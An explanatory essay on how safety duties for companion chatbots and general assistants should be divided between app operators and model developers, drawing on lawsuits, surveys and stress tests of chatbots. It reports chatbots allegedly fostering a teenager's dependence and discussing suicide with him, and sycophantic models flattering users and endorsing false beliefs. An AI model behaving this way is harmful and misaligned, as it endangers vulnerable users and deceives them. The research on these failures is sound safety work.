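# Which AI products and models mandatory safety duties should cover: companion chatbots and general-purpose models

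## The products, the models beneath them and the duties in question

A companion chatbot is an AI system that acts as a friend, partner or confidant to its user over repeated conversations. Well-known examples are Replika, Nomi, Chai and Character.AI. Many people also seek company from general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which are chatbots that their makers offer for any task. All of these products run on a general-purpose model, which is a trained AI model that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. The company offering a chatbot sometimes trained the model itself, but often it uses one that another developer trained.

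Since 2025 several governments have placed safety duties on the makers of such systems, and legislators in many other places are drafting them. Legislators must specify who owes each duty. For example, a person might come to harm after months of talking to a chatbot as a friend. The duty to look for that danger beforehand could fall on the company that offers the product, the company that trained the underlying model, or both.

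### From the model to the user

The model developer is the company that trains the general-purpose model. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, and it depends mostly on the number of parameters and the number of tokens processed. Lawmakers use training compute as a rough measure of a model's power.

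The developer can keep the finished model on its own servers and charge other companies for access, or it can publish the parameters, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and the developer usually cannot tell who has done so.

A modifier is a company that changes an existing model before use, usually by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a much smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. For a companion app, the examples might be thousands of affectionate conversations in one character's voice.

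The operator is the company that makes the chatbot available to users. It writes the system prompt, which is the set of instructions the model receives before every conversation. It also decides who may sign up, what the chatbot stores about each user, and whether it sends unprompted messages. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) describes Replika, Chai, Nomi and Character.AI as products of both retraining and system prompts, which together give the user a persona that stays the same from day to day.

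One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI is both model developer and operator, because it trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT. A small start-up might be both modifier and operator, using a model whose developer does not know the start-up exists.

Character.AI shows how much the roles can overlap. Its history appears in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida on whether a lawsuit could go ahead. At that stage, the judge had to take the plaintiff's account as true. According to that account, Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked on a conversational model called LaMDA. In 2021 Google refused their request to release it publicly, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and founded Character Technologies, which launched its own model to the public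 about a year later. From May 2023 Google's cloud business supplied the chips that ran that model. In August 2024 Google licensed the start-up's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

Character Technologies was both model developer and operator. Google was its host and later its licensee, and the plaintiff alleged that the underlying model began at Google. Users could also create characters by entering a name, a description and a definition, although the plaintiff alleged that these characters depended mainly on Character Technologies' own programming and training data. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025) reports that Google's spokesman called the two companies "entirely separate" and denied that Google had designed any part of the app.

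### Three duties

The duties in dispute are risk management, testing before release and monitoring after release.

Risk management means working out in advance how a system could hurt people, judging how likely and how serious each harm is, acting to reduce it, and repeating this when the system changes. Suppose an operator plans to let its chatbot store personal details for months. Its staff record that some lonely users may come to depend on the chatbot, and they decide to leave the feature off for anyone under 18.

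Testing before release means checking how the system handles those dangers while the company can still hold it back. Staff might run several hundred scripted conversations in which a simulated teenager mentions self-harm, and postpone the launch if the chatbot too often fails to point to a crisis line. In October 2026 the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens, which was already on sale, an "unacceptable risk", partly because it did not reliably recommend a hotline or a professional to teenagers in crisis. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues that a legal duty to assess risks would probably have led OpenAI to find the problem before launch. This is a guess by a group that campaigns for such a duty, but scripted conversations can expose this kind of failure.

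Monitoring after release means watching how the system behaves with real users and acting on the findings. An operator might count the conversations that trigger its self-harm detector each month, have trained staff read a sample, and change the chatbot if its replies are bad. Acting on the findings matters as much as collecting them, as one of the lawsuits below illustrates.

Few American companies owe all three duties. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), the Future of Privacy Forum's review of that year's state bills, found that they generally left out impact assessments and audits. Legislators relied instead on notices telling users that they are talking to a machine and, for companion chatbots, on procedures for responding to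 talk of suicide. An earlier draft of California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, required a third-party audit, but legislators removed it before the bill passed. The final law does include a limited form of monitoring. From July 2027, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, operators must report each year to a state office on their suicide-prevention procedures and on how often they referred users to crisis services.

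### Sewell Setzer, Adam Raine and the lawsuits since

Two deaths did much to put the question before legislators. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when the app was rated for ages 12 and up. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted to it within a couple of months. He talked mostly with characters based on figures from *Game of Thrones*, and these exchanges turned romantic and sexual. He also talked with a character presented as a licensed therapist. He wrote in a journal that he had fallen in love with one of the characters. His parents took him to a real therapist, who did not know about the app and attributed his troubles to social media. He died by suicide in February 2024.

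Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October. In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed part of the case and let the rest proceed. The family settled in January 2026, so no court ruled on whether her account was true.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry, history and Spanish homework, according to his family's amended complaint, Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI*. In October he used it to study the driving rules, and by late autumn he was telling it about loneliness and anxiety. His parents allege that it became his closest confidant, that it discouraged him from letting his family see how bad things were, and that it discussed suicide with him for months and offered to draft a note. He was sending a few dozen messages a day in January 2025 and more than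 300 by April. He died on April 11. When his parents sued, OpenAI said it was saddened by his death, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide* (2025). The case was still ongoing in September 2026.

The parents' allegations involve all three duties. They say that OpenAI cut short its safety testing to launch GPT-4o, the model Adam used, sooner. They say that five days before the May 2024 launch, the company replaced an instruction to refuse talk of self-harm with one to keep the conversation going. They also say that OpenAI's own systems tracked their son's decline while nobody stepped in. If that last allegation is true, the company was already monitoring but had no obligation to respond.

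Setzer used Character.AI, a product built for companionship, while Raine started using ChatGPT for help with homework, and the relationship grew out of that ordinary use. A law confined to products marketed as companions would have covered Character.AI and very likely missed ChatGPT.

Neither case is strong evidence of how often chatbots cause harm. Fraser and colleagues write that the incidents as a whole are rare relative to the number of users and do not establish general causation, though they do reveal plausible ways in which serious harm occurs. There is also some evidence of benefit. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a Stanford study in which 3 per cent of young adults using a companion chatbot credited it with temporarily halting suicidal thoughts.

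Lawsuits have nevertheless continued. By September 2026 there were at least 75 in federal and state courts over alleged harms from chatbots, many of them involving children, according to the review of court records reported in NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). Some lawsuits involve general assistants and adults. In one, the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, alleges that he died by suicide after forming a relationship with Google's Gemini. Google replied that AI models are not perfect and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis line.

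Plaintiffs filed 13 more complaints against OpenAI over two days in October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The attorneys general complain of some things unrelated to companionship: poor tax advice, the collection of children's data and AI agents that commit computer crimes. But they also describe OpenAI's flattering, human-sounding models as a means of making users dependent, which is close to what families had alleged against Character.AI.

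Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that same month. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that it would keep running while it looked for a buyer, and that Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a perpetual licence to its technology. An operator can therefore fail while its technology passes to another company, and a duty that binds only the original operator would not obviously apply to the new one.

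### Two families of law

Legislators responded to the deaths with laws about companion products. Australia, California and New York introduced enforceable rules for companion chatbots between August and November 2025. Until then, Fraser and colleagues observe, regulators had treated these chatbots as a low-risk use of AI. The EU's AI Act, for instance, subjected them only to basic transparency obligations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills across 34 American states by early 2026.

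A separate set of laws covers the most powerful general-purpose models, whatever products companies build on them. For example, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers of these models to publish detailed disclosures and submit others to regulators. The act is meant to prevent catastrophes such as mass casualties, rather than to govern what a chatbot tells a lonely teenager.

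The two families of law developed separately to address different harms and different companies, so they leave gaps in some places and overlap in others. A general assistant may fall outside the companion laws because its operator sells it for other purposes. The law on powerful models still binds that company, but for other kinds of danger, so nobody owes a specific duty about how the assistant behaves as a confidant. If the companion definition is broad enough, the company has duties under both. A small companion app may also run on a model that neither family covers.

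Much of the current dispute is over whether the laws should cover general assistants. NPR reported that several of the state laws passed in 2026 contain language that will exempt most of the popular chatbots, and that technology companies were heavily involved in drafting many of the bills. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes near-identical bills with new exemptions, and says Google worked on at least three of the bills. By contrast, EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, wrote a model bill to cover every chatbot and every user.

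### Two invented products

Real companies change their products and keep much about them secret, so two invented products make it easier to see what a given scope provision would do.

Product A is a companion app with 400,000 monthly users. Its operator downloaded an open-weight model of 70 billion parameters, which another company had trained on 15 trillion tokens, and fine-tuned it on 2 billion tokens of its own. The operator is therefore also a modifier.

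Product B is a general assistant with 500 million weekly users. Its operator trained the model itself, using 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

To compare the two on training compute, we can use a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each training token. By this rule, training the model beneath Product A took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 6.3 × 10²⁴.

| | Product A | Product B |
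|---|---|---|
| What the operator offers | Companion app | General assistant |
| Users | 400,000 a month | 500 million a week |
| Who trained the general-purpose model | Another company | The operator |
| Training compute of that model | About 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations | 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
| Compute of the operator's fine-tuning | About 8.4 × 10²⁰ operations | Not specified |

The model beneath Product B took roughly 80 times as much compute to train as the one beneath Product A. The fine-tuning that turned a general-purpose model into a companion took about 1/7,500 of the compute used for the original training.

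The number of people at risk differs even more. Fraser and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of about 0.15 per cent for suicidal thoughts or intent on its platform, and from it they calculate more than a million conversations a week. They describe the figure as a share of interactions, but it produces their total only if it is a share of ChatGPT's users, who then numbered around 800 million. At the same rate, Product B would have some 750,000 such users every week and Product A about 600 a month. The true rate on a companion app could be a good deal higher, since people go there to talk about themselves, but it would have to be enormously higher for Product A to have as many such users as Product B.

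## Finding where the harm comes from: the model or the product

If some of Product A's users come to depend on it and end up worse off, the cause may be something the operator added, such as the affectionate persona, months of stored memories, or messages sent when a user has been away for a day. In that case, a plain assistant running on the same model would be fairly safe, and the law should cover companion products. The cause may instead be the model itself, which might have learned in training to agree with whatever users say. Every app built on that model would then have the same fault, and a duty on the model developer would cover them all.

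The harm may also come from how people use a chatbot, whatever its intended purpose. Someone who confides in Product B every night for six months may end up much like a user of Product A, even though Product B was never offered as a companion. How much of the harm a law on companion products missed would then depend on how much people confide in other chatbots.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines a companion as any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. It describes eighteen traits that might harm people and suggests causes for several of them, some in the model and some in the product. A model can pick up anxious, clinging talk from its training text. An operator can close an app, and its users then lose a companion they had bonded with. Pressure to keep people talking can shape the training, the app or both. Knox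 and colleagues offer these links as hypotheses for others to test.

The cleanest test would run both models in both apps. If Product A's app did badly with both models, the app would be at fault. If the open-weight model did badly in both apps, the model would be at fault. If only the original pairing did badly, the app and model would be causing the harm jointly, and testing the model alone would not have revealed it. Outside researchers can rarely run this test because they cannot swap the model behind a commercial app. They rely instead on surveys, tests of finished products, and laboratory experiments on models they can retrain.

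### How many people use chatbots for company

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites two figures common in this debate: 72 per cent of American teenagers have used an AI companion at least once, and 52 per cent use one regularly. The figures come from a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025, and they do not measure the audience of companion apps. According to *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (Axios, 2025), the survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", which included ChatGPT and Claude as well as Character.AI and Replika. The full wording, reproduced in Robb's *AI Companions Presentation*, excluded homework helpers but included chatting about your day, so a teenager who did that with ChatGPT could reasonably have answered yes.

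Figures for individual products suggest that companion apps have a much smaller audience than general-purpose chatbots. In a Pew Research Center survey reported by Scientific American, 59 per cent of American teenagers used ChatGPT, 23 per cent Gemini and 20 per cent Meta AI. According to ConnectSafely's *AI Chatbots & Teen Social Emotional Skills*, 14 per cent of teenagers in lower- and middle-income households used Character.AI, and they were more likely to use it than teenagers in higher-income households.

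Several newer surveys cover what people talk to chatbots about. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* covers teenagers, and Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers a wider age range of children. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey across 16 countries. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of students by the JED Foundation, a mental health organisation. For adults, Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) gives the overall figure, and its *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) gives the figure for young adults.

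| Survey | People asked | Use of chatbots or AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, autumn 2025 | 1,458 Americans aged 13–17 | Casual conversation | 16% |
| Pew, autumn 2025 | The same teenagers | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Pew, February 2026 | American adults | Emotional support | 10% (20% of those under 30) |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 1,204 Americans aged 9–17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems | 37% of those who use AI |
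| Gallup, 2026 | More than 16,000 people aged 15–22 | AI as a companion | 33% |
| JED Foundation, 2026 | 5,500 American students aged 9–17 | Schoolwork, and also company or help in distress | Nearly two-thirds |

Much of the spread comes from the wording. The JED Foundation's category combines companionship with any use when a student is stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. It would presumably include a 15-year-old who told NPR that he kept asking ChatGPT before a chemistry test whether he would be all right. Regular confiding is less common. In the Common Sense Media survey, 13 per cent of young AI users discussed feelings or problems with AI at least once a week, which is about 11 per cent of all the children surveyed.

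Most of this confiding probably happens in general assistants. When Common Sense Media asked children which AI they used most often, 40 per cent named ChatGPT and 24 per cent named a Google product. No companion app appears among the answers, which are listed down to 1 per cent. This evidence is indirect, since a child who uses ChatGPT for homework may still confide in Character.AI.

In companies' own records, companionship looks like a tiny part of what their assistants do. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which uses OpenAI's data, reports that relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 per cent of messages, and games and role-play 0.4 per cent. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) puts emotional conversations of all kinds at 2.9 per cent, with companionship and role-play together under 0.5 per cent.

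Such shares are compatible with the surveys, because a small share of messages can come from a much larger share of people. Suppose 2 per cent of Product B's messages are personal, and the people who write them send as many messages as the average user but devote 20 per cent of them to personal matters. Those people would make up 2 ÷ 20, or 10 per cent, of Product B's users, which is 50 million people a week. Even if they wrote only personal messages, there would be 10 million of them, or 25 times Product A's monthly audience.

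Some relationships with general-purpose assistants are as close as any in a companion app. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum on romantic AI partners, which has more than 75,000 members and where the partner is usually ChatGPT. They also surveyed 43 people in such relationships and interviewed 13. Some people wrote instructions to give the chatbot its character, and some moved a companion to another company's platform to preserve it. Users can therefore create the persona that a companion app's operator would otherwise write. Because the participants were recruited from enthusiasts' forums, the study cannot show how common these relationships are, but it does show that they can form with an assistant that isn't marketed as a companion.

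### Why surveys and lawsuits cannot identify the cause

Young people who use AI a lot are lonelier. In the Common Sense Media survey, 54 per cent of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33 per cent of those who used it less than once a month or never. The gap in happiness was smaller. Children who used AI every day rated their lives at 7.9 out of 10 on average, against 8.5 for those who never used it. The JED Foundation found that students who turned to AI when distressed reported more past suicidal thoughts and attempts.

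The researchers who ran these surveys all acknowledge that lonely or distressed children may be more likely to seek out a chatbot. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest the link runs both ways, according to OPB. Even if that is right, the figures don't help much with scope, because they combine companion apps with general assistants, and the Common Sense Media comparison covers every kind of AI use, including summaries in search results. A legislator could not tell from a proven effect of "AI use" which company to bind.

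Lawsuits such as those over the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine describe particular features and company decisions, but they are poor evidence of how common harm is. A family sues only if it finds the conversations, suspects the chatbot and finds a lawyer, and the lawsuits leave out conversations that went well.

Coincidence also makes it hard to tell whether a very large product causes suicides. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. If Product B's 500 million users had the same rate, about 45,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the product had no effect. Many would have talked to it in their last weeks, and some would have talked to it about dying. If the product caused a few hundred more deaths, that would be a terrible harm, but it would barely show in the total. A few hundred prevented deaths would be just as hard to detect.

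For the same reason, we cannot rank products by counting complaints. Product B has at least 1,250 times as many users as Product A. If each faced ten lawsuits, Product A's rate per user would be at least 1,250 times higher. The number of cases against OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT is more dangerous than a companion app.

### Companion apps and assistants under the same test

Researchers can avoid the problem of different people choosing different chatbots by posing as the user. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) did this with 25 of the most visited chatbots, 15 of them companions and 10 general assistants. They left out pornographic chatbots and those built for mental health. One researcher posed as an adolescent in three emergencies, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault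 and substance use, and used standard prompts with each chatbot. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

| Share of conversations in which the chatbot | Companions (45 conversations) | General assistants (30 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Responded appropriately | 22% | 83% |
| Recognised that the user needed further care | 40% | 90% |
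| Referred the user to a specific resource | 11% | 73% |
| Earned the top rating for empathy | 42% | 93% |

These differences are large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The empathy result is the most surprising, because companions are supposed to be good at empathy. The sample is small, however, and each chatbot had only one conversation per emergency. The researchers finished their analysis in July 2025, so the models are now old.

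The study is good evidence that companion products handled emergencies worse, but poor evidence about why. A companion app may run on a cheaper, weaker model. Its fine-tuning may have eroded the model's earlier safety training. Its system prompt may tell the chatbot to stay in character whatever happens. Or the operator may never have thought about self-harm. All ten general assistants had a published policy on it, but only seven of the fifteen companions did. Brewster and colleagues compared complete products, so their results fit all of these explanations. A weaker model would be at least partly the model developer's fault, while the other causes would be mostly the operator's.

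General assistants failed less often than companions, but they get far more visits. Companions in the study failed to refer the user to a resource 89 per cent of the time, and general assistants 27 per cent. The median general assistant had 152 million visits a month, about 85 times as many as the median companion, which had 1.8 million. If emergencies made up the same share of visits to both, the typical general assistant would leave about 25 times as many people without a referral. Emergencies are probably more common on companion apps, but they would have to be about 25 times more common for the two numbers to be equal.

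Other tests have covered one kind of product at a time. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) presented ten therapy and companion bots with three fictional teenagers who proposed bad or dangerous ideas. The bots endorsed the idea in 19 of 60 cases. General assistants have failed tests too. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of such tests, describes one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which a researcher posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm and received harmful content 44 per cent of the time. In November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) judged ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support. The four had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but consistently missed signs of other mental health conditions.

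Explicit talk of suicide is the easiest kind to catch, and developers have worked hardest on it since the first lawsuits. But teenagers often hint at suicidal thoughts, joke about them, or reveal them gradually over several days. A chatbot can pass a test made up of explicit statements and still miss most of the signs a real teenager would give. This matters for any law that lets the company choose the test.

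### What operators build around the model

Rauh and colleagues studied the parts of a companion app that its operator certainly controls. They listed more than 130 apps and chose the five most popular that focus on simulated relationships and let users customise a character: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. A researcher followed a script in each app to sign up, use the free version, then buy and cancel a subscription. The script also included leaving the app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours to record any notifications. Other team members watched the recordings and marked dark patterns, which are interfaces that steer or mislead users for the designer's benefit and at the users' expense.

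All five apps had many. The team counted 87 instances of false, hidden or delayed information alone. Replika shows its character living in a furnished room and keeping a diary, which suggests that the character keeps living while the app is closed. Linky has slot machines and daily tasks, and sends messages from what look like other human users. HiWaifu shows a full-screen advertisement when the user opens a chat and suggests similar characters when the user leaves.

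Testing a model would not reveal slot machines or notification settings, because they are part of the product. If these features cause harm, only the operator can have caused it or can remove it. But Rauh and colleagues did not measure harm, and they tested no general assistants for comparison. Many mobile games also use daily tasks and slot machines. The worry is that companion apps use them on people who believe a friend is waiting, which is plausible, but the study cannot confirm it.

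General assistants also have a product layer around the model, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT's in August 2026 when it launched ChatGPT for Teens. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes this as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, with no separate model, that OpenAI switches on for users it knows or suspects to be teenagers. The institute, which is part of Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT in July and early August and repeated the tests after the launch. The before-and-after comparison covered more than 4,000 prompts and led to the "unacceptable risk" rating in October.

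Three child psychiatrists had decided beforehand that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. ChatGPT named a hotline in 33 per cent of its replies to those prompts before the launch and 23 per cent after it. Referrals to a specific kind of professional fell from 68 to 58 per cent. Advice to involve a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 per cent. The averages hide some much bigger changes:

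| Topic of the prompt | Replies naming a hotline, before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

If OpenAI changed only the teen settings, this is strong evidence that the layer around a model can greatly change its behaviour, for better or worse. The institute warns that OpenAI may also have updated the model between July and September. If it did, nobody outside the company can separate the two effects. This uncertainty matters little for the scope of the duties in ChatGPT's case, because OpenAI controls both the model and the settings. It would matter a good deal for Product A, because the operator might blame the model's developer, and the developer might blame the operator's settings.

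OpenAI's written rules for users under 18 bar the model from presenting itself as a friend or suggesting that it has personal feelings. As part of the same assessment, the institute tried 168 prompts of the kind a lonely or curious teenager might send. The replies were mostly the same as before the launch, in several cases almost word for word. When a tester said her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it told her she did not have to stop. It reliably pointed testers to a trusted adult when they described trouble with another person, but rarely when the trouble was their attachment to ChatGPT. It refused explicit romantic and sexual role-play both before and after the launch.

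The friendly manner may come from the model's training and be hard to suppress with settings added on top. Or OpenAI may have put more effort into blocking sexual content than into changing the tone. I would not choose between these explanations on this evidence alone, but either way, a general assistant was behaving like a companion towards accounts that OpenAI knew belonged to children.

OpenAI disputes the findings and told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have finished before parental controls were active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). That is a serious objection to one result, in which more than a dozen new accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders and no linked parent received an alert. OpenAI says accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but the institute says some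 of its accounts had been linked for longer. The timing objection does not obviously affect the hotline figures, because ChatGPT can name a hotline without parental controls. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates, according to the same article.

The assessment also records improvements. In the 2026 tests, ChatGPT did not directly help with suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and the clinicians thought much of its advice was sound. The remaining failures concern what it leaves out and how it presents itself.

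### Experiments that change one thing at a time

To trace a fault to the model or the product with any confidence, a researcher has to change one and keep everything else the same. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) did this for the affectionate manner that companion apps aim for, in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*. They rewrote a few thousand chatbot replies in a warmer tone without changing the content, then fine-tuned five models of different sizes (four open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-4o) on the results. They then asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general facts, conspiracy theories and medicine.

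The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on these tasks. They were also more likely to agree with false beliefs that users stated, especially if the user sounded sad. To test whether fine-tuning in general had caused the errors, the researchers used the same method to train cold versions. Those did not show the same rise in errors, so the warmth itself seems to have been responsible.

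The most important detail for a scope provision is that the warm models still did about as well as the originals on standard tests of ability. A developer could test a model thoroughly and publish excellent results, and a modifier could then make it markedly less reliable with a small amount of cheap training. The developer's results would not reveal this. However, the experiment measured wrong answers, and nobody in it was harmed. We have to infer that a chatbot that endorses a sad person's false beliefs about medicine will also do badly with a sad person's false beliefs about themselves, though that seems likely to me.

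Ibrahim and colleagues also tried producing warmth through the system prompt alone. Errors increased again, but the effect was weaker and less consistent. This means an operator can make a model more error-prone through persona instructions without changing its parameters, and so without becoming a modifier. The users in Lee and colleagues' study who write such instructions themselves can presumably do the same.

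Sycophancy, or agreeing too readily with the user, is also common in models that have not been adapted into companions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 leading models people's accounts of their own actions, including cases of deceit and harm to others. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50 per cent more often than human respondents did. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and rated its answers more highly.

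That last finding helps explain how models acquire the fault. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had become "overly flattering or agreeable", in the company's words as quoted by Lee and colleagues. The update reached hundreds of millions of people through a general assistant, so a duty on companion apps would not have covered it.

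Lee and colleagues found that people with AI partners described model updates and new safety limits as more disruptive to the relationship than the opinions of friends or the public. When OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that their companion had changed. The app had stayed largely the same, so part of what they were attached to must have come from the model. Yet some of them rebuilt the same companion on another company's model with their own instructions, so part of it came from the persona too.

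Harm that arises in long conversations is harder to attribute to the model or the product. In August 2025, in *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, the model might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but give an unsafe answer many messages later. OpenAI is well placed to know this, but it gave no figures. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured a related problem. They gave 15 models the same tasks either in a single message or spread over several, and performance was on average 39 per cent worse when the tasks were spread out. This shows that models lose track as a conversation develops, but the tasks were things like writing code, so the study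 did not measure how much of their caution they lose.

The weakness begins in the model, but an operator can limit its effect by capping the length of a chat, starting afresh each day, or reminding the user to take a break. The Youth AI Safety Institute saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts to ChatGPT for Teens, both in chats of more than 150 messages. Testers who sent close to 400 prompts in three hours, spread over different chats, saw none. The reminder apparently counts messages in a single chat, so a teenager who keeps opening new chats could go on all evening without seeing one. Companion apps have more reason than most to let conversations run, because a companion that forgets the user every day is less appealing.

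All these experiments measure what chatbots produce or how people react to a brief exchange. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, followed people for longer. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Everyone used the same underlying model, so the study comes close to testing product features alone.

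The features made modest differences. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence at first, but the advantage shrank among people who used the chatbot heavily. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent at the end, whichever version they had, and this was the clearest pattern. The researchers assigned the versions at random but not the time spent, so lonely people may just have talked for longer. The study also had no group without a chatbot. It is some evidence against the idea that one feature, such as a charming voice, causes most of the harm. It provides little evidence about a persona that professes love, since no participant was given one.

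The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since worked on sycophancy and crisis responses, so the error rates have probably changed. I expect the basic mechanism to last longer, because companies still fine-tune models for warmth and users still prefer to hear that they are right.

For Product A, this evidence points first to the operator, which fine-tuned the model for affection, wrote the persona and decided when the app should send messages. Good test results for the open-weight model would offer little reassurance, because after those tests the operator changed the behaviour that matters most. The developer still bears some responsibility. If its model already flatters people and loses its caution in long conversations, every companion app built on it starts with those weaknesses, and a small operator may be unable to remove them through training.

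One company controls every layer of Product B, so it can fix a fault wherever it lies. A scope provision is more likely to err by excluding that company, because it never offered its assistant as a companion. On the earlier assumptions, 50 million people a week confide in Product B. If it harmed one in 1,000 of them, it would harm 50,000 people. Product A would have to harm one in eight of its users to harm as many.

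## Choosing whom to bind: operators, model developers or both

Whether a law binds the operator or the model developer makes little difference for Product B, because one company is both. The choice matters a great deal for Product A, since a separate company published the model and may never have heard of the app.

### The case for binding operators

The operator chooses the persona, memory and prompts that turn a model into a companion, and it is the only company that sees how people use the product. If a thousand people start talking to the companion for six hours a day, the operator will see it in its records, but the developer of a downloaded model will never find out. The operator can also act quickly, since rewriting a system prompt takes an afternoon, while retraining a large model can take months.

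A duty on operators also applies where the risk arises. The same model may play a boyfriend in one app and summarise contracts in another, and the contract company does not need a plan for emotional dependence. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Benjamin Laufer, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose model to build software that summarises doctors' notes. That company decides how to test the summaries in clinical use, who reviews them and how to catch errors. The model's developer cannot foresee every clinical use.

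A duty on operators may also make models safer. An operator held responsible for harm has a reason to choose a safer model and pay more for it, and if many operators do so, developers will compete on safety.

However, an operator may be unable to find or fix a fault in the model it builds on, such as safeguards that become less reliable in long conversations.

Cost is another problem, because a serious testing programme costs much the same however many users a product has. A programme costing $200,000 a year would cost 50 cents for each of Product A's monthly users and 0.04 cents for each of Product B's weekly users. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe the worry that putting every requirement on companies like Product A's operator would burden the "little guy" and slow the technology's adoption. Small operators should still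 have safety duties, but the cost is a reason not to make each of them repeat work that a developer could do once.

### The case for binding model developers

Suppose 200 companion apps use one developer's model, and the model responds badly when people hint at suicide. The developer can retrain it once and improve all 200 apps. If the law binds only operators, each company has to write its own filters, and some will write poor ones.

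The developer alone chooses the original training data and which answers to reward in training. If a model flatters people because its developer rewarded answers that users liked, an operator can only work around the flattery. Developers also tend to have far more staff and computing power than operators. Laufer and colleagues add that enforcing a law app by app could miss the largest firms, which have the most influence over how the technology develops.

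A law that bound only model developers would have the opposite gap, giving what Laufer and colleagues call a "free pass" to companies that make money from risky uses. The app companies, not the model developers, added the slot machines in Linky and the diary that Replika's character keeps.

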